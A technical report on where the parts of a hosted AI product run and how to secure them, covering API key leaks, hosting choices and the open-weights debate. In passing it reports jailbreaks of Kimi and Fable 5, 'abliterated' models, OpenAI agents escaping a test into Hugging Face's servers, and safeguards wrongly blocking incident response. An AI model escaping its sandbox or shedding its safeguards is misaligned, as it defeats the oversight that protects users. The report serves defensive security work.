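# Server-hosted AI models: where the application and the weights run, and how to secure each part

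## What an AI product consists of and where each part runs

A server-hosted AI model runs on machines in a data centre, and other software reaches it over a network. Most chat assistants, coding tools and customer-service bots work this way. The company behind the product writes a fairly ordinary application that sends text to the model and gets text back. The model is usually a large language model, a neural network that takes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly outputs a likely next token until the answer is complete.

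"A company's AI leaked" could mean that outsiders have its customer records, its source code, a password or the model itself. These are stored on different machines, often with different owners, and one can leak without the others. So anyone who wants to secure an AI product, or judge whether it is secure, first needs to know what its parts are and where each one runs.

This report uses an insurer's claims assistant as its example throughout. Customers type questions into a phone app. The app connects to a backend, a program that belongs to the insurer and runs on its own servers, and the backend calls a model that another company hosts. The backend can also search a store of claim documents and send email. It makes 50,000 requests to the model a day, averaging 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each. The daily total is 100 million input tokens and 25 million output tokens.

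### The parts

Application code is the product's software apart from the model: the app or web page, the backend, the prompts, the tool definitions and the business rules. Builders of AI agents (products in which the model can trigger actions as well as answer) call much of this layer the harness. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model. Application code also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the application places before each conversation, such as a rule that the assistant must never promise a payout.

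Tools are functions that the model can request by name, such as "search the claim documents" or "send an email". Data stores are the databases and document collections that those functions read and change.

The model API is the network interface the application uses to send requests to the hosted model. Each request carries an API key, a secret string the provider uses to identify and bill the caller. A small product can call the model API directly, but some companies put a gateway in between, a service that holds the keys, routes requests to one or more model APIs, and records usage.

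The inference server, which sits behind the API, is the software and machine that load the model, accept requests and return output. The model consists of weights and model code. The weights are the numbers that training produced, often hundreds of billions of them, stored in large files. The model code is the program that defines the network's structure and computes outputs from the weights. The file list in Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download, shows this split, with a 126-line configuration file and 212 lines of Python configuration code alongside 62 numbered weight files.

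The table below assumes that another company hosts the model, which is one of several arrangements. "Loss" means that an outsider gets a copy of the part or takes control of it.

| Part | Where it usually runs | Who controls it | What its loss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | The customer's phone (app) and the insurer's servers (backend) | The insurer, though every customer holds a copy of the app | Competitors learn the design; attackers learn where the checks are |
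| System prompt | The backend, which sends it with each request | The insurer | The business rules in it, and a hint of how to word an attack |
| Gateway | The insurer's servers or a supplier's | The insurer or the supplier | The API keys and any logs of customers' questions |
| Model API | The provider's servers | The provider; the insurer holds a key | With a stolen key, charges on the insurer's account and an exhausted quota |
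| Inference server | Machines with AI chips in a data centre | The provider | The text of requests in progress, possibly from many customers, and a path to the weights |
| Model code | The inference server | The model's developer | The network's design, and half of what a thief needs to run the weights |
| Weights | Storage and chip memory in the data centre | The developer and whoever hosts for it | The model itself, for good, since nobody can recall a copy |
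| Tools | The insurer's servers and the services they call | The insurer | Emails and record changes in the insurer's name |
| Data stores | The insurer's servers or cloud account | The insurer | Customers' medical reports, bank details and claim histories |

### One request through the claims assistant

Suppose a customer wants to know whether the insurer has approved a water-damage claim and wants the decision letter by email. Several steps in handling this request cross a trust boundary, which is a point where data or commands pass between parts that different parties control or that have different permissions.

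1. The app sends the question and the customer's login token to the backend. This is the first trust boundary. The customer controls the phone and can take the app apart, so the backend has to check whatever arrives. For the same reason the API key stays off the phone: OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* tells developers never to put a key in a browser or mobile app, where a malicious user can take it and make requests on the owner's account.
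2. The backend checks the login and puts together a request to the model: the system prompt, the conversation so far, the new question, and a list of the tools with the arguments each one takes. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026), a company's description of its own agent, gives nearly the same bundle, plus some facts about the programmer's machine.
3. The backend, or the gateway if there is one, adds the API key and sends the request to the model API. Here the customer's words cross a trust boundary from the insurer to the provider.
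4. The provider's API service checks the key, records the usage and passes the text to an inference server. This trust boundary lies inside the provider. The API service takes traffic from the open internet, whereas the inference server has the weights and may be working for other tenants (customers who share the same hosted system) at that moment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024), in joint guidance with other government agencies, advises operators to protect the boundary between the AI system and the surrounding IT, and to limit access to the weights to a few privileged users under two-person control.
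5. The inference server converts the text to tokens, runs the model code on the weights and generates output. There is no answer for the customer yet. The output is a short structured request with the name of the document-search tool and a claim number in it.
6. The output goes back to the backend, across a trust boundary that is easy to miss, because text from a model is about to become a command. The backend checks that the claim belongs to this customer, fetches the decision letter from the document store, and sends the model API a second request with the earlier messages and the letter.
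7. The new output requests the email tool. The backend compares the address with the one on file and passes the letter to a mail service, which is one more trust boundary, since the letter now leaves the company. A third request to the model reports that the email went out.
8. This time the output is plain text. The backend sends it to the app, and the customer reads it.

One question has therefore cost three requests to the model. If every question did, the day's 50,000 requests would cover about 16,700 questions.

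The 500-token answer on the phone is about 2 kilobytes of text, at roughly four characters per token in English. Nothing else from the model reaches the phone. The weights and the model code stay on the inference server throughout.

The insurer's backend sent the email. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." The application supplies a description of each tool, and the model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments. The application then runs the operation and includes the result in the next request. The model never receives the tool's source code. For web search, web fetching, code execution and tool search, Anthropic instead runs the operation on its own servers, and a single request may trigger several searches before the application gets a response. Anthropic's software, rather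 than the model, still runs these operations, but the insurer's backend can't check each step. An insurer that enables such a tool should count it as part of the system.

Keeping the action in application code lets the insurer refuse a request, but it does not make the requests trustworthy. A claim file can contain a letter or invoice written by an outsider, and *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) lists document retrieval among the ways an attacker can steer a model's behaviour.

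### How large the weights are

The size of a model's weights follows from a simple product:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A parameter is one weight. Each parameter takes two bytes when stored at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits, and half a byte at 4 bits. One trillion parameters stored at 8 bits take 1 terabyte (TB).

The formula matches the sizes of published models well at 16 bits but gives sizes that are a little low at 4 bits. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a supercomputing centre, lists the same Moonshot model at about 2 TB with 16-bit weights and about 594 gigabytes (GB) with 4-bit weights. The first figure implies a trillion parameters, for which the formula gives 500 GB at 4 bits. The larger model in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits. The formula gives 1.4 TB for it, but the cloud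 company Hyperstack measured the files at 1.56 TB. Such differences are normal because low-precision formats also store scaling factors for small blocks of weights, and developers often leave some layers at higher precision.

Application code is tiny by comparison. A program of 100,000 lines, at some 40 characters a line, takes up about 4 megabytes (MB), so a terabyte of weights is 250,000 times larger. A phone with 12 GB of memory could not hold one fiftieth of those weights. (Small models do fit on phones, and a company that ships one gives its weights to every customer.)

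### What a thief needs besides the weights

Someone who steals the insurer's application code gets a client for a model that runs elsewhere, while someone who steals the weights gets the model itself and doesn't need the insurer's software. The model takes in tokens and outputs tokens, regardless of which program supplies them. A new application can be quick to write. Barbaste and colleagues describe a research agent, Mini-SWE-Agent, that has roughly 100 lines of code and reported scores on a standard coding test in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the developers reported the scores themselves, with different models and at different dates, but it does show how little code a working application needs.

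The thief does need model code that matches the weights exactly. Weight files commonly list the name and shape of each array of numbers, which gives a skilled engineer a good start, but the order of operations and many details of the calculation are in the code. Running a model can go wrong even when it is published with official instructions. In a deployment report on Moonshot AI's public page for Kimi K3, a user describes loading the weights onto 16 Nvidia H200 chips with two inference programs. The first, a development version of vLLM, took up 130 GB on each chip where the user expected 98, and left too little memory to serve requests. The second, SGLang, loaded the same files at about 103 GB a chip and worked. A thief with a secret model would have no instructions to follow and nobody to ask for help, unless the stolen files included the model code.

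The weights have to fit in the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, with room left over for the text being processed. For a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct* gives 16 Nvidia H800s as the smallest workable installation. A thief couldn't run such a model on a laptop but could rent the hardware. Hyperstack served the much larger Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s, at its own price of $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day, and the model was answering eleven minutes after the software started. A criminal group or a state would have to pay for the hardware, but that isn't much of a barrier.

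### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 the AI company Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of one of its applications, Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding assistant that runs on the programmer's own computer and sends requests to a Claude model on servers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 to npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, with a source map included. A source map is a debugging file that links the compressed code in a release to the original, readable code. This one pointed to a ZIP archive of the complete source in Anthropic's cloud storage, which anyone with the link could open. The build software produces source maps unless a developer switches them off, and one line in a configuration file would have kept the map out of the package.

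The security researcher Chaofan Shou spotted the file and posted about it, and within hours copies had spread across the code-sharing site GitHub. The leaked code was about 513,000 lines in 1,906 files, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026), or about 20 MB at 40 characters a line. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that the leak did not include the weights. Anthropic told her that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

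Even so, the files revealed the system prompts, around 40 tools with a permission check for each, and a component of about 46,000 lines that manages calls to the model API. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) found dozens of switches for features that looked finished but had not shipped, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. Competitors could use these to infer Anthropic's product plans. The code was also useful to attackers, because someone who can see where an application filters hostile text can more easily write text that gets past the filter. A community project, Claw Code, soon rebuilt the design in two other programming languages. Barbaste and colleagues used the leaked snapshot as one of their eleven specimens.

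It is debatable how much of what the leak revealed was new. Every user's machine already had a compressed copy of Claude Code, and one commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that anyone could have read the prompts there. The leak still mattered, because original names and comments make half a million lines far easier to follow, but code on a customer's computer was never much of a secret. Some companies publish such code themselves. OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex CLI, in the open, and Google did the same with Gemini CLI before it announced a closed-source successor in May 2026.

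Nobody could run the Claude model from the archive. Even a complete copy of Claude Code still has to send its requests to Anthropic's API with a valid account, or to another company's model. Criminals took advantage of people who didn't understand this. Help Net Security describes a GitHub page that offered a version of the leaked code with enterprise features "unlocked" and no message limits. Editing a client cannot remove a limit that the provider's servers enforce. The download installed a program that steals information from the victim's computer.

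## Choosing where the model runs

The insurer can get a model for its claims assistant in five ways. It can call the model developer's API. It can reach the same model through a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs the model as a managed service alongside any other systems the insurer has there. It can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use, and run it on its own servers. It can license a proprietary model and install it in its own data centre. Or it can put a small model on every customer's phone.

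Whoever administers a machine can normally read its memory, which holds both the weights and the prompt (the text that the application sends) while a model is answering. Most of the table below follows from this. "Can read" means that no technical measure prevents reading, though a contract may forbid it.

| Arrangement | Who can read the weights | Who can read the prompts | Who patches the server | Who can switch the model off |
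|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, or a government that orders it to |
| Cloud platform's managed service | The developer and the cloud company | The cloud company, and the developer if the terms allow it | The cloud company | The cloud company, the developer or a government |
| Open-weight model on the product owner's servers | Anyone | The product owner, and the landlord if it rents the machines | The product owner | The product owner; a government can outlaw its use |
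| Proprietary model on the customer's premises | The developer, and the customer too unless the hardware prevents it | The customer | The customer and the developer, as the contract divides the work | The customer, or the developer through its licence |
| Model on the user's device | The developer and any user with the right skills | The user, and the app's maker if the app sends them on | Nobody, since there is no server; the app's maker issues updates | The app's maker, but only in copies that still accept its updates |

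Calling the developer's API takes the least work, but the developer sees everything the application sends. Software checks most of this data. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. The developer may also keep the text. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model so that its staff can investigate jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Under such a rule, a medical report that the insurer's backend sent with a question would stay with the developer for 30 days. The company introduced the rule with Fable, so the insurer has to check the terms for the model it plans to use.

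The developer's patches arrive without any effort by the customer, and the customer can't refuse them. In June 2026 Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that stops one known jailbreak in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that it also flags harmless coding requests more often than before. When a request is blocked, the service sends it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A claims assistant has little to do with code and would probably never be affected. Still, an insurer that has tested its prompts on one model may sometimes get answers from another.

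With a managed service, the cloud company runs the inference server and therefore handles the prompts. The developer may also receive them, depending on the platform's terms and sometimes on the model, and the insurer should get the answer in writing. A managed service is practical because the insurer's security staff can use the accounts, logs and network rules they already have for their other cloud systems. But the developer still controls access to the model. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after a suspension in June, it restored its own services first and promised to re-enable AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as it could.

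An open-weight model on the insurer's own servers keeps the prompts in the company, and no supplier can withdraw it. But the insurer has to do its own patching, and popular inference programs have had serious flaws (described in "Securing the inference server and separating its users"). It also has to pay for the chips around the clock. The 32 rented chips on which Hyperstack served Kimi K3 cost $1,536 a day. If that one installation could handle the assistant's 125 million tokens a day, the hardware would cost about $12.30 per million tokens, excluding staff wages. The insurer can compare that figure with API prices. A smaller model would cost much less and may be enough for questions about water damage.

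Installing a proprietary model on a customer's premises means the developer has to put its most valuable files in a building it doesn't control. Developers can consider this because confidential computing runs a program in hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator cannot read. The customer keeps its prompts on site but still depends on the developer for new versions and the licence. This mostly makes sense for an organisation that already runs its own data centre and has a strong reason to keep its data there.

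### Models on the user's device

A model that runs on the phone works without a connection, lets the customer's words stay on the device, and costs the insurer nothing per request. But it also gives a copy of the weights to everyone who installs the app, including people who want to steal them.

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2021) is the classic measurement of how well apps guard such models. The researchers collected 46,753 popular apps from American and Chinese app markets and identified 1,468 that used machine learning. Of these, 41% did not protect their models at all, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy the file. Other apps used encryption or some other protection. The researchers extracted the models from 66% of those by running each app and watching what it did, a technique they called unsophisticated. Most of the extracted models were commercial products, for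 jobs such as recognising faces and reading bank cards.

The percentages describe small, specialised models in apps from five years ago, so they don't show how many of today's apps would let someone extract a language model. But the weakness that the researchers exploited remains, because the model still runs on a device that the user owns.

Suppose the insurer encrypts the model file before it ships the app. The phone can't calculate with encrypted weights in the ordinary way, so the app needs a key to decrypt them first. The key is either inside the app, where a patient attacker can find it, or on a server that sends it to every genuine copy of the app, in which case the attacker can get it by running a genuine copy. The decrypted weights are then in the phone's memory. The phone's owner can unlock its operating system, attach a debugger (a tool for inspecting a running program) and copy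 that memory to a file. The insurer can make each step more tedious by scrambling its code or having the app refuse to start on an unlocked phone, but these checks run on the attacker's phone, where the attacker can remove them.

Phones have small protected areas in hardware that even the owner can't easily read. These work well for storing a key or a fingerprint. But a language model takes up gigabytes and has to run on the phone's fast processors, usually outside the protected area, so the phone loads the weights into ordinary memory when the model starts running.

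All customers normally get the same model file, so the first person to extract it can post it for everyone else. An update that deletes the model from customers' phones won't remove the thief's copy. The thief can also test attacks on that copy with no usage limit and no account to ban. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a list of security controls from the American research institute RAND, therefore recommends storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices. It also recommends encrypting stored weights, which is good advice for a server whose keys are kept elsewhere.

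If an app contains an unmodified open-weight model, the weights are already public, so the maker has no need to keep them secret and can choose device hosting purely on cost, speed and privacy. Theft becomes a concern when a company ships weights that it has spent money to train or adapt.

### The dispute over closed hosting and open weights

In July 2026 the choice between hosted and downloadable models became a political dispute in the United States. Reports had suggested that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Supporters of open weights organised a public letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to it three days later.

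The case for closed hosting is that the developer keeps control of the model after release. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that once the weights are out, the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. A hosting company can do these things. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case where Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the same people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would not have seen their requests.

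Users can also remove the safeguards from weights they hold. "Abliteration" alters a model so that it stops refusing requests. CBS News found more than 8,000 models under that search term on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. Mindgard bypassed the safeguards in Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6 without abliteration. Over a week, its researcher interfered with the model's system instructions and got it to operate as if it were in a test environment, after which it produced instructions for weapons.

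Mindgard's result is weaker evidence against open weights than it looks, because jailbreaks work on closed models too. Researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Fable 5 within days of its release. But the developer of a closed model can update its safeguards for every user, and Anthropic did so in under three weeks by training and deploying a new classifier. Moonshot could improve its next release or the copy it hosts, but it can't change the copies other people have downloaded.

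Supporters of open weights made their case on 24 July in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). CBS News counted more than 70 companies behind the letter, and by 3 August the list had grown to more than 270 companies and organisations. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they deny that prohibition is the right response. They write that open weights let an organisation control its own data, adapt a model to its needs and avoid dependence on a single provider. They also argue that closed hosting is itself dangerous. If a few companies hold all the advanced models, each is a single point of failure, and a closed model can be breached or go wrong in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

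At least one good case supports their argument from defence. In July OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to stay inside a cyber-security test, broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face wanted to use advanced closed models to analyse the attackers' code. CBS News reports that safeguards on models including Claude Opus and Fable blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attempted attack, and that the company used open-weight models instead. Defenders can't wait for a supplier to relax its safeguards during an incident.

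Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the weights are public. But he rejected the claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, and wrote that the opposite seemed at least as likely.

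The two sides are closer on the law than the headlines suggested. They disagree about dangerous models, and specifically about whether wide access helps the people who find and fix weaknesses more than it helps those who exploit them. Nobody has measured this. The Hugging Face investigation is one example in favor of wide access and the bans on Claude accounts are one in favor of central control, but neither is strong evidence of which effect is larger.

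Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies from competitors. Nvidia and cloud companies also have a stake, since they sell chips and rent machines to whoever runs a model. But companies' positions do not always match their business models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined the letter over its first weekend, although both offer mostly closed models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya took a middle position in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. It found Anthropic's cyber-security concerns credible but doubted that restrictions would stop sophisticated attackers, and it recommended regulating models by capability and risk rather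 than by openness alone.

The argument about misuse is mostly irrelevant to the insurer, because it concerns what strangers do with a model, and the insurer can monitor its own assistant wherever the weights came from. The arguments about local data and dependence on a supplier apply to it directly. An open-weight model does carry one security risk for the insurer, because an attacker can download the same model and practice a manipulation privately before trying it on the claims assistant.

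### When a supplier withdraws the model

Customers who depend on a host can lose access to a model suddenly, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June the US government sent it an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

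The government had learned of a report by Amazon's researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic disputed that this justified a recall. It found in its own tests that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight series, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But if it is right, the directive removed a hosted model within hours because of an ability that anyone could still get by running an open-weight model on their own hardware.

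The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users had Fable 5 back on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on X that his side had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. If the claims assistant had depended on Fable 5 alone, it would have been down for 18 full days and missed 900,000 requests. Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so an insurer that had already tested its prompts on Opus 4.8 could have switched the same evening.

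Because of the directive, companies with foreign staff or customers may also need to check their users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the case, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for this. If a supplier could apply such a directive selectively, an insurer might have to sort its policyholders by nationality or lose the service for all of them.

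Similar interruptions could well happen again. Anthropic objected to how the government had acted, but it supports a statutory power to block unsafe deployments. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that on 30 November Amodei also asked for the government to have authority to halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular code editor, moved more slowly, and OpenAI, the supplier, made the decision itself. Cursor had offered OpenAI's models to programmers for nearly four years. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of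 control. OpenAI said it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Cursor would keep the existing models for the 76 days of notice but get no new ones, including the forthcoming Astra.

The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. The editor, by then renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI got stronger protections over how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*.

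Cursor's users could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid standard prices, or used the other companies' models that the editor offered. Even so, Cursor's owner spent three months not knowing whether it could keep a central part of the product, for a reason unrelated to how the product worked. An insurer is unlikely to provoke a similar dispute, but it may well be bought by another company, so it should look for a change-of-control clause before it signs.

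### The choice for the claims assistant

The insurer should use a managed service on the cloud platform where it already keeps its claim documents. The cloud company can already technically access those documents, so running the model there gives no new party access, provided the terms prevent the model's developer from seeing the prompts. If the insurer keeps the documents in its own building, the cloud company would also be a new party, and the developer's API is about as good.

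The work also suits a hosted model. The assistant's 50,000 requests a day average one every 1.7 seconds, but traffic drops at night and surges after every storm. A host that charges by the token can handle the surges without charging for idle time, while the insurer's own chips would sit idle for much of the day and might still be too few on the morning after a flood. The insurer would also have to hire specialists to patch its inference server quickly when a flaw is disclosed.

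Even with a model on the phone, the insurer would still need the backend to check each request and run the tools. A small model on the phone might help customers word a question or fill in a form. That model should be open-weight and contain nothing the insurer wants to keep private.

The weak point of the managed service is that the insurer can lose access to the model, and the June suspension affected the cloud platforms too. The insurer therefore needs a second model from a different developer, preferably an open-weight one. It should keep its own copy of the files, which no one can recall. A model such as the 594 GB version of Kimi K2.6 costs little to store. A Chinese model would be an odd backup for an American company while officials are discussing a ban, but OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also have open-weight models. Staff should run the same set of test claims through both models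 whenever the prompts change, because a prompt that produces the right tool request from one model may produce a wrong one from another.

Renting chips for the second model only in an emergency would be cheapest, but the insurer might not be able to get them, because many other customers would want the same chips the evening of a sudden suspension. Reserving a small installation in advance costs more, but it would let the insurer keep answering urgent claims while its staff handle the rest by phone.

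The order of preference reverses if a regulator or a large client forbids the insurer from sending medical records to an outside company. Mishcon de Reya lists sensitive data and regulated work among the legitimate uses of open models, and this case would qualify. The insurer would then run an open-weight model on its own machines as the main system, and pay for the chips and specialists to keep the records in-house.

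## Controlling who can call the model

The insurer has chosen a managed service on its cloud platform and has to make sure that only its own assistant uses the model. A hosted model accepts requests from any program that presents a valid credential, usually an API key, so anyone who copies the key can use the model at the insurer's expense. The insurer also has to control what its customers can reach through the assistant, because all 50,000 requests a day arrive under the insurer's credential and the provider can't tell one policyholder from another.

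### Keep the API key on the backend

If a developer puts the API key in a phone app so that the app can call the model API directly, anyone who has the app can extract the key. They can unpack the app and search its files for text in the format of a key. Even if the developer scrambles the key and encrypts the connection, the app has to send the key with every request, and the phone's owner can record it. A key in a web page is even easier to find, since a browser will show any visitor the code it has downloaded.

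*LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) measured how often Android developers make this mistake. The researchers' program examined 2,950 apps that seemed likely to use a language model and gained unrestricted use of the model in 120. It built 65 working attack scripts from credentials in the apps' files, 27 of them for OpenAI's API. Another 13 scripts used keys captured while the app was running. The true numbers are probably higher, because the program often failed to find the chatbot screen. When the researchers found that screen by hand in 40 of the failed cases, the program broke into 18 more apps. One developer ignored their warning for months and replied only after an attack had cost the company money.

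*Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched the home pages of about 10 million sites as a browser loads them. It found 1,037 strings in the format of an OpenAI key. OpenAI's API accepted 181 of them, and these appeared on 256 sites. Across 14 providers, the study confirmed 1,748 working credentials, which had been visible for 12 months on average. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% existed only in the files that a build program produces for the live site. A company that scans its source code but not its finished website would miss those.

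The largest count covers public source code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub in 2025. Of these, 1,275,105 belonged to AI services, 81% more than the year before. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits written with the help of Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits, although the gap had closed by December. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, and its "AI services" include search and retrieval products as well as models. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that such a count depends on the detector's definitions and does not show that a key was live or that anyone exploited it. This caution seems important because, in the OpenAI result from Demir and colleagues, more than four in five of the strings that looked like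 keys no longer worked or never had.

The key therefore belongs on the backend, but not in the backend's source code. The insurer should store the key in a secrets manager, a service that encrypts keys and releases them to the programs that need them. It should also keep production keys off developers' laptops and out of chat messages. GitGuardian traced 28% of incidents entirely to places outside code repositories, such as Slack and Jira. It also analysed what one piece of malware had stolen from 6,943 computers, mostly automated build machines, and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Keys should also stay out of prompts, because the model could repeat them to a customer.

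### Authenticate each user

With the key on the backend, a stranger can no longer call the model API directly but can still send requests to the backend. If the backend answers everyone, the insurer is giving strangers free use of a general-purpose model.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 513 open-source projects that turn free chat products into APIs for other software. It mentions one called Chipotlai Max, which connected coding programs to the customer-support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle. A project like this doesn't need a stolen API key, because the chatbot's own backend supplies the key. The researchers traced 1,588 routes to a model through these projects, and 83.2% of the routes reproduced the web requests that the original product makes. Developers created 93% of the projects in 2026. The study counts published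 code rather than traffic, so it doesn't show how much money the companies lost.

The insurer's backend should require a login before it sends anything to the model, and it should count each customer's requests. A limit per account doesn't always hold, since 19.1% of the routes in the study could select among accounts or rotate them, which spreads requests over several free allowances. (People who copy a model through its API use fraudulent accounts for the same reason, as "Limiting what can be copied through the API" explains.) The insurer has an advantage over most chatbot owners because it can tie each account to a policy, and few people will buy many policies just to use the model for free. A public chatbot for quotes would not have this protection, so it needs its own small budget.

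The backend also has to enforce the limits itself. Of 181 apps that Ibrahim and colleagues examined by hand, 68 limited the length of a question. The researchers bypassed the limit in 63 of them because only the app's text box enforced it. The other five checked the length on the server. For the same reason, the backend should choose the model and set the maximum length of the answer instead of accepting either from the app.

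### Use short-lived credentials with narrow permissions

An ordinary API key works until someone revokes it, and often nobody does. GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

Cloud platforms generally offer an alternative to permanent keys. An administrator gives the backend's machine an identity and grants that identity permission to use the model. When the backend starts, it requests a credential from the platform. The platform checks which machine sent the request and issues a credential that expires, typically within hours. The backend fetches a new one before the old one expires. The insurer no longer has a permanent key that an employee could upload by accident, and a credential that a thief finds in an old log file will have expired. An attacker who controls the backend can keep requesting new credentials, so the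 insurer still needs to secure that machine. If the insurer uses a developer's API that accepts only permanent keys, it should keep the key in the secrets manager and replace it regularly.

Each credential should also grant only the permissions its application needs. The claims assistant only has to send text to one model and, in an emergency, to the backup, so its credential shouldn't allow it to enable other models, create users, issue new keys or read files uploaded by another department. Testing and production should have separate credentials, so that a careless test can't expose the production credential or use up its quota.

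Broad permissions on API keys put Google's customers at risk when the company added its Gemini models to its existing key system. For years Google had told developers that the keys for services such as Maps were safe to put in a web page, since they only identified a project for billing. But by default a new key worked for every service enabled in the project. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes how a developer could put a Maps key on a website, as instructed, and a colleague could enable Gemini in the same project, perhaps years later. The public key would then work for Gemini too, and Google sent no warning. Anyone who copied the key from the page could read files that the project had stored through Gemini, run up charges and exhaust the quota.

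Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched an archive of public web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. One had been on a Google product's website since at least February 2023. Google at first said the behaviour was intended. A week later it reclassified the report as a bug, then began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. It also said that new keys from its AI Studio would work only for Gemini by default. When the disclosure period ended in February 2026, Leon had not yet seen a fix for the underlying cause.

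Phone apps contain the same kind of key. ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026) reports that the security company CloudSEK found 32 such keys in 22 popular apps that together have over 500 million users. That total does not measure how many people were harmed. Another company, Quokka, found more than 35,000 Google keys in about 250,000 apps, but a key works for Gemini only if its project has Gemini enabled and nobody has restricted the key.

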